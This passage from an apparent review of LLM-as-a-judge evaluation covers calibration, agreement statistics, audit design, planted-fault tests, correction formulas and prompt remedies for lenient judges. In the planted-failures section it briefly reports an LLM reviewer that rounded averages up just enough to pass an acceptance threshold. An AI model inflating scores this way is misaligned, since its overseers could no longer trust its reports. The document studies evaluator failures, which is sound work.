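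*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration error for 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. When the models stated their own confidence, the error ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-235B, which was right on 77% of the pairs, to 74 points for Mistral-Nemo, which was right on 20%. Changing how confidence was measured didn't help much. GPT-4o's error was 39 points with stated confidence, 45 with token probabilities and 47 when confidence was the share of ten repeated answers that agreed.

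The worst of these figures are probably too high. Six of the 14 models were right less than half the time when choosing between two answers, which is worse than random guessing, so the scoring probably counted other outcomes as errors too, such as verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

Overconfidence also differs from leniency, because a judge can be too sure of its rejections. Calibration error does not show which way the mistakes go. The probability of relevance that a judge assigns to a passage is more informative, because a lenient judge sets it too high. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared such probabilities with TREC assessors' labels. Of the 2021 passages to which Jev, the model that returns only structured decisions, gave a probability above 0.9, only 66% were relevant. None of the other models tested was well calibrated either.

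### Changing the prompt or correcting the numbers

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, tested whether giving the judge a personality would improve its confidence ratings. Five models graded passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks and a related collection, then rated their confidence in each grade from 0 to 100. They did this without a personality and with a high or low level of each of the "Big Five" personality traits. Low agreeableness, which made the judge blunt and sceptical, was the most reliable way to bring grades closer to people's, but the gains were small. With DeepSeek-v3, for example, it raised kappa on the related collection from 0.275 to 0.308. Low conscientiousness gave the best balance between low confidence in wrong grades and high confidence in right ones.

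A judge can improve that balance without getting better at recognising its errors. The score combines average confidence in right grades with average doubt about wrong ones, using a harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. A judge that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.18 and one that always reports 50% scores 0.50, though both are as confident in their wrong grades as in their right ones. The low-conscientiousness prompt describes a casual person who forgets tasks, and it may have lowered the models' confidence in everything. Stated confidence did hold some information, however. Chen and colleagues trained a program to predict human grades from the grades and confidence ratings given under all 11 conditions, and it did worse without the ratings.

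Another approach is to correct the probabilities afterwards. Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to a set of human labels and replaces each probability *p* with

$$p'=\sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p)+b\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where σ turns the result back into a probability. The slope *a* spreads the probabilities out or squeezes them together, and *b* moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling fits only the slope. Zhuang and colleagues fitted the two numbers on 2,257 labelled passages from 2019, and the same correction removed much of the error on the 2021 passages.

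Corrections carry over less well to new tasks. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct in eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to summarising. They then fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another, 1,176 times. In the main set of 448 transfers, Platt scaling made the probabilities worse 34% of the time. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task made them worse 9% of the time.

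That comparison changes both the method and the source of the labels. Temperature scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 13% of transfers, so much of the improvement came from fitting one number instead of two. Each correction was also fitted on only 24 answers from the old task, while Zhuang and colleagues used far more and kept the same question and grade definitions. A correction is therefore safest when it is fitted on many labels and the task stays the same.

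Even a perfect correction of this kind leaves the verdicts in the same order of probability, so it can't make the judge's errors easier to identify. In Afrin and Shihab's main set, a correct answer received a higher probability than an incorrect one only 61% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. Confidence can help people decide which verdicts to check first, but if they check only the uncertain ones, they will miss the confident wrong acceptances that make a judge lenient.

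### How raw agreement hides leniency

Most reports on a judge give the share of its verdicts that match people's. Suppose people have labelled 100 outputs acceptable and 100 unacceptable, and a judge accepts 96 of the acceptable ones and 60 of the unacceptable ones. It agrees with people on 136 of the 200, or 68%. Its sensitivity is 96% and its specificity 40%. The same judge looks very different when the mix of outputs changes:

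| Share of outputs that are acceptable | Share the judge accepts | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19%, as in a Deep Learning pool | 66.8% | 50.6% | 0.18 | 96% / 40% |
| 50% | 78.0% | 68.0% | 0.36 | 96% / 40% |
| 90% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 0.40 | 96% / 40% |

When 90% of outputs are acceptable, a program that accepts everything reaches 90% agreement, so agreement of 90.4% is only slightly better. Kappa gives that program a score of 0, although kappa still varies with the proportion of acceptable outputs.

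Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 68% in every row. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked five models 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. But a strict judge with the two rates reversed, at 40% sensitivity and 96% specificity, would have the same balanced accuracy. Detecting leniency requires both rates, which is why Sun and colleagues plotted them against each other.

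Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared the percent agreement and kappa of 21 judges, using about 541,000 verdicts on three benchmarks of paired answers. On MT-Bench, agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time, but its kappa, the highest of any judge, was 0.51.

Correcting for chance explains only part of the gap between agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about a third, since a verdict can be the first answer, the second or a tie. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Most of the remaining gap probably arose because they excluded pairs that people had called ties from the agreement figure but seem to have included them in kappa. On RewardBench, where people always preferred one answer, the average gap was only about 10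 points. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the study handled ties.

Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be very consistent and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 when it repeated the same comparisons, but it chose one position about 69% of the time across both orders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, similarly concludes that averaging repeated calls makes a biased score more stable but not more accurate.

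Norman and colleagues propose five checks before anyone relies on a judge: reporting kappa, swapping the order of the answers, repeating the test at least three times, using two different benchmarks, and looking for position bias whenever a judge is highly consistent. These checks are sensible for a pairwise judge, but none separates wrong acceptances from wrong rejections, so a lenient pointwise judge could pass them all.

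### Choosing outputs for the audit

An audit for leniency needs plenty of outputs that people rejected, because those are the only ones a judge can wrongly accept. If 90% of outputs are acceptable, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 unacceptable ones. A judge that rejects eight of them has a measured specificity of 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 61%. With 100 unacceptable outputs and the same specificity, the interval narrows to 31–50%. (These are Wilson intervals, which stay within 0 and 100% and work well in small samples.)

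The sample should also include close cases, which for search means plenty of passages that people graded 1, ideally alongside passages graded 2 for the same query. A third group, drawn at random, shows how common each grade is in normal use. Without it, the auditor can measure the judge's error rates but can't tell how much those errors inflate its scores.

People should label the outputs before they see the judge's verdicts, and the auditor should decide in advance how to settle disagreements among the labelers, because that choice can change the measured agreement. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Other LLMs can't replace the human labelers, because they may be lenient too. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four LLM judges were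 more permissive than the stricter of two clinicians, so comparing the judges with each other wouldn't have revealed their leniency.

Errors in the human labels can make a good judge look lenient. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are acceptable, and people reject all 100 bad ones plus 5% of the acceptable ones, or 145 in total. A perfect judge accepts 45 of those 145, so its measured specificity is 69%, while its measured sensitivity is 100%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction, but it requires the human error rates and assumes that people and the judge err independently. That assumption fails if the same on-topic passages mislead both.

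Someone should therefore read the disagreements before concluding that the judge is wrong. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms, cases where a judge had flagged an answer even though it avoided the error planted for it. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, in two the labels were wrong, and one was unclear. These cases concerned strictness, but answers that a judge seems to have wrongly accepted need the same review.

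### From a table of grades to error rates

The next step is to tabulate the judge's grades against people's. Suppose an audit uses 100 passages at each human grade and produces these results:

| Human grade | Judge gives 0 | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 22 | 7 | 1 | +0.39 |
| 1 | 8 | 37 | 40 | 15 | +0.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 13 | 45 | 40 | +0.23 |
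| 3 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 70 | -0.35 |

The judge overrated 125 of the 400 passages (31%) and underrated 53 (13%), and its mean error was +0.22 of a grade. These totals depend on the sample having equal numbers of passages at each grade, which no real pool has. In a typical Deep Learning pool, where most passages are 0s, a judge with the same error rates at each grade would overrate 34% of passages and underrate 5%, with a mean error of +0.36.

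The rows for grades 0 and 1 are the most important. If a 2 or 3 counts as acceptance, the judge rejected 92% of the 0s (95% interval 85–96%) but only 45% of the 1s (36–55%), a difference that chance can't explain. In the typical pool, the two rates combine into a specificity of 82%. If many passages share a query, the true uncertainty is larger, because one misunderstood query can cause several errors. Zhuang and colleagues account for this by resampling whole queries rather than single passages.

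Careless grading can also produce a positive mean error. The row for grade 2 helps rule out this explanation, since a judge can err in either direction on those passages. This judge raised 40 of them and lowered 15, which careless grading alone is unlikely to produce. If the judge's labels will be used to rank systems, the auditor also needs to compare rankings, preferably with a top-weighted correlation.

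The share of top scores is a quick check for compression. In the typical pool, this judge would give a 3 to 12.6% of the passages, about twice the human share of 6%. The auditor can track the judge's share without human labels, and a sudden rise is a reason to investigate. A high share alone doesn't prove leniency. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), human annotators also put nearly all their ratings at the top of the scale. As a result, kappa and a similar statistic were only 0.09 to 0.14, although the annotators mostly gave similar ratings and ranked the three set-ups in the same order.

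When a judge scores several criteria and then gives an overall verdict, the auditor should check how far the verdict depends on those scores, because strict scores are little evidence of a strict verdict if the verdict hardly depends on them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tried to predict four judges' overall verdicts from their own scores for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning.

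### Planted failures

Human-labelled outputs may not include the failure an auditor wants to test for, so the auditor can take a good output, damage it in a known way and see whether the score falls. In a search audit, if the auditor deletes the sentence that answers the query, a relevant passage's grade should fall to 1. Adding the query to a non-relevant passage, as in the earlier inserted-sentence experiments, should not change its grade.

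Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, describe a tool that automates such tests. One LLM plans and writes the changes, another checks them, and the judge then scores both versions. The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show how much ordinary accuracy can miss:

| Judge | Accuracy on unchanged answers | Planted faults caught, written by Qwen 3.8 Max | Planted faults caught, written by Kimi K3 |
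|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 48.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 41.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 10.0% | 9.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's catch rate was 19 percentage points higher when Kimi K3 wrote the faults, so the rate depends partly on the faults and not only on the judge. Some planted faults may have been too mild to make a solution wrong, in which case the judge was right to accept it. The LLM that checks the changes is supposed to screen out such faults, but it can make mistakes.

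People should therefore check the planted faults. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests judges on 2,092 items with deliberately subtle errors. An automatic filter marked 431 of the items as not subtle enough even after repeated attempts. One of the researchers read all 431 and confirmed that each contained its planted error, and leaving them out changed no result by more than 2.4 points. Even a well-made set shows only how a judge handles the faults someone thought to plant, and real systems may fail in other ways.

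The auditor should also record how far the score falls, because a judge can flag a fault but barely penalise it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested an LLM that reviewed research packages with planted flaws. The LLM marked one type of flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but the score didn't drop as far as the grading rules required. In 17 of 23 packages, the LLM also rounded the overall average up just enough to pass the acceptance threshold.

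### Swapped orders and graded damage

An auditor should show a pairwise judge every pair in both orders. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) did this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using a benchmark of deliberately misleading answers. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict on 32% of the pairs, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 did so on 14.7%. Swapping the order reveals position bias but not leniency, and it misses a judge that prefers the worse answer in both orders.

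Damaging an output in steps shows how bad it must become before the judge lowers its score. *Litmus* (2026) describes a test that corrupts ten examples per subject at five levels of severity, each adding to the damage of the last. A lenient judge might lower its score only at the fourth or fifth level. *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) describes a method that copies the opening of a good output and then lets the quality decline. The shorter the copied opening, the worse the result. The oracle rankings applied the same idea to whole lists of search results.

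Another way to test a judge is to damage the system rather than its outputs. *GAUGE* (2026) ran one agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 configurations with the same prompt. Some had realistic faults, such as an output limit so low that it cut off the agent's actions halfway. On an automatic check of whether the agent had completed its task, the faulty configurations averaged 0.05 and the rest 0.65. The gap is so wide that a judge that doesn't rank the faulty configurations last has clearly failed. Passing is weaker evidence, because real systems are usually much closer in quality.

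Tests of this kind check the order of the scores, not their level. Suppose four versions of a passage deserve a 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the judge gives them 3, 3, 2 and 2. It never places a worse version above a better one, but it accepts all four. Hassell and colleagues also warn that an audit without human labels can't establish that a stable verdict is correct. Planting faults in a passage or damaging it by degrees can show where a judge fails to react, but measuring the judge's leniency still requires people to decide what each output deserves.

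### When to repeat the audit

A new version of the judge can change scores even if the outputs stay the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, upgrading to a newer model from the same family moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Newer or larger models aren't reliably better judges. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets, and only two of the 18 comparisons showed a clear gain in accuracy. Providers can also change a hosted model without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues point out, so using the same model name doesn't guarantee that the judge is unchanged.

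The simplest protection is to keep a fixed set of outputs and have the judge rescore them on a schedule. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 20 essays were enough to catch four of five shifts between versions. This requires no new human labels, because the auditor compares the judge's new scores with its earlier ones. If the scores move, the existing human labels for those outputs show whether the judge has become more or less lenient. The same test is needed after a change to the prompt or the program that extracts the score, because both are part of the judge.

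A fixed set contains only old outputs, so it can't reveal the leniency that develops when new systems have corrected only the failures the judge detects. Reliability figures also depend on the outputs being scored. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example where a standard reliability statistic was 0.52 for an LLM judge and would have been the same for a scorer that made no errors, because the statistic mostly reflected the set of responses. When the systems change, people therefore need to label new outputs, including enough rejected and borderline ones to measure specificity again.

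## Reducing leniency and correcting scores

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct its scores afterwards or change how it judges. Correction is simpler because it changes neither the judge nor its verdicts.

### Correcting an acceptance rate

The correction solves the earlier error model for the true rate:

$$\text{corrected rate}=\frac{\text{measured rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

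Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The very lenient judge, with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, accepted 91.8% of system A's outputs. The formula gives 0.168 / 0.21 = 0.80, A's true rate.

Dividing by 0.21 also enlarges any sampling error in the measured rate almost fivefold. If the judge accepted 92.8% of a sample instead of 91.8%, the corrected rate would be 85%. An error in the specificity has a similar effect. If an audit estimated it at 0.20 instead of 0.25, the corrected rate would be 74%, and at 0.30 it would be 84%.

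The correction can't make systems easier to tell apart after their scores have been compressed. If the error rates are the same for every system, it multiplies the gap between two systems' scores and the noise in that gap by the same factor. The systems stay in the same order, and a gap that was too small to distinguish from chance still is.

### How precise the corrected rate is

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for errors in both the measured rate and the judge's estimated error rates. Let *p* be the measured rate over *n* outputs, θ the corrected rate, *q₁* the sensitivity estimated from *m₁* acceptable outputs, and *q₀* the specificity estimated from *m₀* unacceptable ones. The standard error is

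$$\frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected rate. For small samples, Lee and colleagues first add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary incorrect verdict to each human-labelled group, and make similar small adjustments elsewhere. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels. Their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the raw rate almost always missed it.

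A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. The next table shows the results of the full method for a system with a true rate of 80%. Each judge scores 1,000 outputs, and people label 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable outputs to measure that judge's error rates. In the last row, people instead label 200 randomly chosen outputs from the system, with no judge.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
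| Very lenient judge (sensitivity 0.96, specificity 0.25), corrected | 63–100% |
| Slightly lenient judge (0.95, 0.80), corrected | 74–87% |
| People only | 74–85% |

For a single system, the human labels alone do at least as well as either judge. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat using the same labels to evaluate the system directly. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. When they corrected its estimates of six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. The correction is therefore most useful when one set of human labels can serve many systems.

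The best way to divide the human labels between acceptable and unacceptable outputs depends on how common acceptable outputs are. For the very lenient judge and system A, the formula is most precise when about 71 of 200 labels go to unacceptable outputs. In a Deep Learning pool, where only 19% of passages are relevant, about 181 of the 200 should go to non-relevant passages. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first and using the results to divide the rest.

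### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction still works when the share of acceptable outputs changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A simpler method adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts to the measured rate, but it becomes inaccurate when that share changes. Suppose half the outputs in the human-labelled set are acceptable. The very lenient judge accepts 85.5% of that set, so the simpler method subtracts 35.5 points from every score and puts system A at 56% instead of 80%.

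Neither method works if the judge is more lenient towards one system than another. Suppose it accepts 75% of A's bad outputs but 85% of B's, and B's true rate is 70%, ten points below A's. The judge accepts 92.7% of B's outputs overall, and the formula, still using a specificity of 0.25, corrects this to 84%. B now appears four points better than A. The raw scores also put B ahead, but by less than one point, so the correction made the wrong ranking look like a clear result.

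Measuring the specificity separately for each system would solve this, but it removes most of the reason for using a judge. Finding 100 unacceptable outputs from system A means labelling about 500 at random, and those labels alone estimate A's true rate to within about 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest a partial solution that needs fewer labels, which is to measure error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correct each group's score and combine the results. In search, the groups could be passages with many or few query words. This helps only if the groups capture whatever makes the judge treat the systems differently.

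With graded labels, the correction needs the probability that the judge gives each grade to an item of each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that favoured the middle of a six-point scale, with 1,000 items to score and 200 human labels. The correction brought the estimated number of items at four grades much closer to the truth, but barely changed the size of the error at the other two. They did not test it on relevance labels. Even a perfect correction would show only how many passages deserve each grade, not which ones, so it can't repair an nDCG score, which depends on where each passage ranks.

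### Combining many judges

*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary by AICET, the National University of Singapore centre behind the code-feedback study, compares three ways of combining its 14 judges to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid. The errors below are the largest for any model, in percentage points.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 |
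| Reject if at least 4 of 14 judges reject | 2.8 |
| Regression trained on five human-labelled sets | 1.2 |

A majority vote does little to reduce leniency because most judges miss the same bad output. Suppose each of 14 judges independently catches 25% of invalid feedback and wrongly rejects 4% of valid feedback. A majority would catch only about 1% of the invalid items. Requiring four rejections would catch 48% while rejecting only 0.2% of the valid items. Real judges share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The four-vote rule was also less affected by missing or malformed verdicts, which made up 9.7% of the total. Another group of judges might need a different number of votes.

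The regression estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity from models whose feedback people have already labelled, then uses these rates to estimate the share of valid feedback from a new model. AICET reports that the regression beat every ensemble even with only one labelled set, but that labelling all five sets took about 200 person-hours.

People had labelled feedback from only six models, so each round of training on five left one for testing. About 92% of the labelled feedback was valid, so guessing 92% for a new model might also come close if the models are similar. The regression improves only the estimate for a whole model, whereas the four-vote rule can identify individual items to reject. Neither test used relevance labels.

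### Stricter prompts and fuller statements of the need

Changing the prompt can make the judge itself less lenient, but a lower average score doesn't prove that the judge has improved. Suppose we changed a random 30% of the very lenient judge's acceptances to rejections. System A's score would fall from 91.8% to 64.3%, but the gap between A and B would shrink from 2.1 points to 1.5. A remedy separates systems better only if it raises Youden's J, which requires the acceptance rate to fall more for bad outputs than for good ones.

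A fuller statement of the searcher's need gives the judge grounds for rejecting passages that are merely on topic. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, LLMs expanded each Deep Learning query into a title, a description of the need and a narrative explaining which passages count. Four open models then graded the passages. The share they considered relevant fell from 71% to 60% on the 2019 data and from 63% to 51% on the 2020 data, while the human shares were 44% and 32%. These figures count a grade of 1 as relevant, so they don't show whether leniency changed at the more important boundary between 1 and 2.

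The detailed results for gpt-oss-120b fill that gap. The "2 or 3" columns show the share of passages that received either grade:

| What the judge received | Average, 2019 | 2 or 3, 2019 | Kappa, 2019 | Average, 2020 | 2 or 3, 2020 | Kappa, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 1.14 | 29% | 0.41 | 0.93 | 21% | 0.39 |
| Statement written from the query | 0.74 | 11% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 11% | 0.40 |
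| Statement written from the query and two example passages | 0.88 | 18% | 0.46 | 0.74 | 15% | 0.45 |
| Human labels | 0.79 | 27% | – | 0.52 | 15% | – |

With the statement written from the query alone, the judge's average grade in 2019 was close to the human average, but the judge was much too strict about what counts as an answer. It gave a 2 or 3 to 11% of passages, while people gave those grades to 27%, and agreement fell slightly. This remedy worked best when the LLM writing the statement also saw one relevant and one non-relevant passage, which requires a few human labels for each query. On Robust04, an older TREC collection that already had full statements written by people, the human statements gave a kappa of 0.56 and the LLM-written ones at most 0.44.

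Fuller statements also made the labels somewhat more reusable. The researchers removed the passages that only one team had found and checked how much the system ranking changed. With nDCG over the top 20 results, the top-weighted correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.829 to 0.864 on the 2019 data and from 0.883 to 0.916 on the 2020 data. Over the top ten results, the correlation barely changed.

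### Separate criteria and worked examples

Another approach is to ask several narrow questions instead of one broad one. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Llama 3 8B graded each passage on four criteria: how exactly it answers the query, whether it is on topic, how much of it concerns the query, and whether it provides useful context. A final prompt combined these grades into one relevance label. On passages from the 2023 Deep Learning track, these labels put systems in much the same order as human labels did, with a tau of 0.952. UMBRELA's prompt reached 0.931 with the same model, but it did slightly better than the criteria-based method on the 2019 data and equally well on the 2020 data.

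The labels were still very lenient:

| Human grade | Passages | Judge gave 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,994 | 41% |
| 1 | 1,233 | 65% |
| 2 | 808 | 86% |
| 3 | 377 | 90% |

The judge's specificity was only 50%. When its label differed from the human one by at least two grades, it was too high 92% of the time. There is no matching table for UMBRELA, so it isn't clear whether the separate criteria made the judge more or less lenient, but they made it about 5.4 times slower with this model. The separate criteria also let an evaluator replace the final prompt with a sum of the four grades and raise the total needed for a 2. That would make the judge stricter, but it would also miss some relevant passages.

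Worked examples can show a judge what deserves rejection. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ChartJudgeBench*, asked models that read images to accept or reject edited charts. An edit was acceptable only if it did what the user had asked and left everything else unchanged. They compared five models' specificity without examples and with four:

| Judge | Sensitivity, no examples | Specificity, no examples | Specificity, four examples | Change |
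|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.1% | 64.0% | 84.3% | +20.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 69.6% | 82.5% | +12.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 84.0% | 27.9% | 32.2% | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.0% | 54.6% | 58.1% | +3.5 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 77.3% | 32.6% | 32.0% | -0.6 |

The two strongest judges gained the most, perhaps because they could already detect the faults and the examples only had to show that those faults justified rejecting a chart. Wu and colleagues don't report sensitivity with the examples, so the judges may also have rejected more good charts. Gemini 3 Pro would still separate good edits from bad ones better than before unless its sensitivity fell below about 75%. Training a model to criticise doesn't necessarily make it stricter. LLaVA-Critic-R1, which had such training, accepted 72% of the edits, while its base model accepted 49%.

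Examples can also make a judge more lenient, as the Labrador example in Benescu and de Jong's prompt may have done. For relevance labels, the most useful examples would probably be on-topic passages without an answer, each graded 1. Wu and colleagues' results come from charts, and such examples still need to be tested with a relevance judge.

### Reference answers and source material

The earlier comparisons between tasks suggested that judges are stricter when they have a reference answer, but the tasks differed in other ways too. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) changed only what the judge saw. In one test, the judge checked 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of which contained an error according to human annotators. The reference was a correct summary written by a person.

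| Judge saw the summary and | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 56.5% | 80% |
| The reference summary | 55.2% | 85% |
| The article | 76.9% | 31% |
| The article and the reference summary | 61.8% | 70% |

Adding the reference undid most of the benefit of giving the judge the article. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the judge treating facts missing from the reference as errors, even when the summary is correct. The reference therefore did harm by making the judge stricter, not more lenient. The judge here was already too strict without a reference. Giving it the article improved its accuracy by greatly reducing false alarms, although it also caught fewer real errors (84% instead of 93%).

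Giving the judge a reference answer helped when a question had only one right answer. On 500 pairs of answers to factual questions, balanced accuracy was 64.5% when the judge saw only the question and answer, 85.2% with background text and 91.9% with the correct answer. Part of that last gain is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught more of the wrong answers with the reference, 88% compared with 85% with the background text.

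Giving judges the source document improved their accuracy more than using a more expensive model did. On 1,100 factual claims, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 had a balanced accuracy of 56–59% without the document and 78–80% with it. The researchers work for Hosho, an AI company, and ran these tests on public datasets.

None of the tests involved relevance labels. A search query with one factual answer resembles the factual questions, so a reference could help a judge notice that a passage is on topic but lacks the answer. For a broad query, a reference might make the judge reject useful passages that give a different answer. A list of acceptable answers or essential facts would reduce that risk, but someone would have to write and check it.

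### Score scales

Changing the scale can lower scores without improving the judgments. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales and converted every grade to a range of 0 to 100. On 500 difficult chat prompts, the average converted grade was 97.4 with a scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 with one from 0 to 100 and 88.3 with one from 0.3 to 0.7.

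Some of these shifts occurred because the model tended to give round scores. On the scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the top score in 79% of 2,284 evaluations. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a 7.0, equivalent to 80 out of 100, in 58% of them. The judge looks stricter on the second scale, but answers that share a 7.0 are just as hard to tell apart as answers that share a 5. Telling the model to give the maximum to a fully correct answer removed most of the difference between scales on mathematics problems, but much less of it on the chat prompts.

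Kim and colleagues don't report which scale best separated good answers from bad ones. Girrbach and colleagues found that a ten-point scale was hardly better at this than a five-point one. For relevance labels, Yu and colleagues reduced overrating by asking for four grades and converting them to yes or no. A grade for passages that are on topic but don't contain an answer may therefore be more useful than extra grades at the top.

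### Scores from token probabilities

An LLM assigns a probability to every grade before it outputs one. Instead of keeping only the most probable grade, an evaluator can average all of them, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{k=0}^{3}k\,P(\text{grade}=k)$$

Suppose two passages both receive a 3. For the first, the judge assigns a probability of 0.90 to a 3 and 0.10 to a 2, so the expected score is 2.90. For the second, it assigns 0.55 to a 3 and 0.45 to a 1, so the expected score is 2.10. Using the expected scores breaks the tie without extra calls to the model.

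How well probability-weighted scores break ties depends on whether the judge is less certain about the worse passage. Yu and colleagues' small models were usually very confident, and about as confident in wrong labels as in right ones, so many ties would be broken by tiny differences that may mean little. The weighting also does little to reduce leniency, because when the judge confidently overrates a passage, the weighted score stays close to the inflated grade.

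An evaluator can also use the judge's probabilities for each grade to set a stricter cutoff, for example by accepting a passage only if the combined probability of a 2 or 3 exceeds 0.9. This lowers the acceptance rate but leaves the passages in the same order. The evaluator should choose the cutoff using human labels, because judges' probabilities are often too high. Some hosted models don't provide token probabilities, so the evaluator has to estimate them by having the model grade the same passage many times.

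### Pairwise judging

Pairwise judging addresses compression most directly because the judge can't give both passages the top grade. It also raised the reliability limit in Anand's study. For relevance labels, the benefit depends on the goal. According to *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Arabzadeh and Clarke found that pairwise choices agreed best with human labels, but yes-or-no and four-grade labels produced better rankings of systems.

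Order bias remains a problem. Wu and colleagues showed judges 1,003 pairs of charts that differed by one planted fault. They counted a pair as correct only if the judge picked the better chart in both orders, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 95.0% of the pairs, GPT-5.2 on 79.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 53.6%. DeepSeek-VL chose the first chart 99.9% of the time and was right on only 0.2% of the pairs. Showing both orders reveals this bias, but the affected pairs end up as ties.

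Pairwise comparison requires many more LLM calls as the number of passages grows. Grading 100 passages separately takes 100 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900. Comparing each passage with one baseline in both orders takes only 200, but the baseline must be similar in quality to the passages. If it is much worse than all of them, every passage wins and the scores bunch together again. Measuring an absolute success rate still requires human labels or separate grades.

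### Which remedies fit which problem

Some remedies make average scores more accurate, while others help separate close outputs. The last column covers only the studies described here.

| Remedy | Effect on average scores | Effect on separation | Tested on relevance labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | Removes the bias if error rates carry over | None | No |
| Regression over many judges | Close to the human rate in one study | Not reported | No |
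| Four-vote rejection rule | Close to the human rate in one study | Probably better | No |
| Fuller statement of the need | Lower, sometimes too low | Slightly better agreement with example passages | Yes |
| Separate criteria | Still too high | Mixed results for ranking systems | Yes |
| Worked examples | Probably lower with strong judges | Unknown without sensitivity | No |
| Reference answers | Depends on the task | Better with one right answer, worse with many | No |
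| Different scale | Can rise or fall | No clear gain | Only yes-or-no against four grades |
| Token probabilities | Little change | Breaks ties, but not always correctly | Only for calibration |
| Pairwise judging | Gives no absolute score | Better on individual pairs | Yes |

An evaluator can combine these remedies, but any statistical correction has to use error rates measured after changes to the prompt, scale or cutoff, because those changes affect the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If a new prompt makes the judge much stricter and the evaluator still uses the old specificity of 0.25, any measured rate below 75% gives a negative corrected rate.
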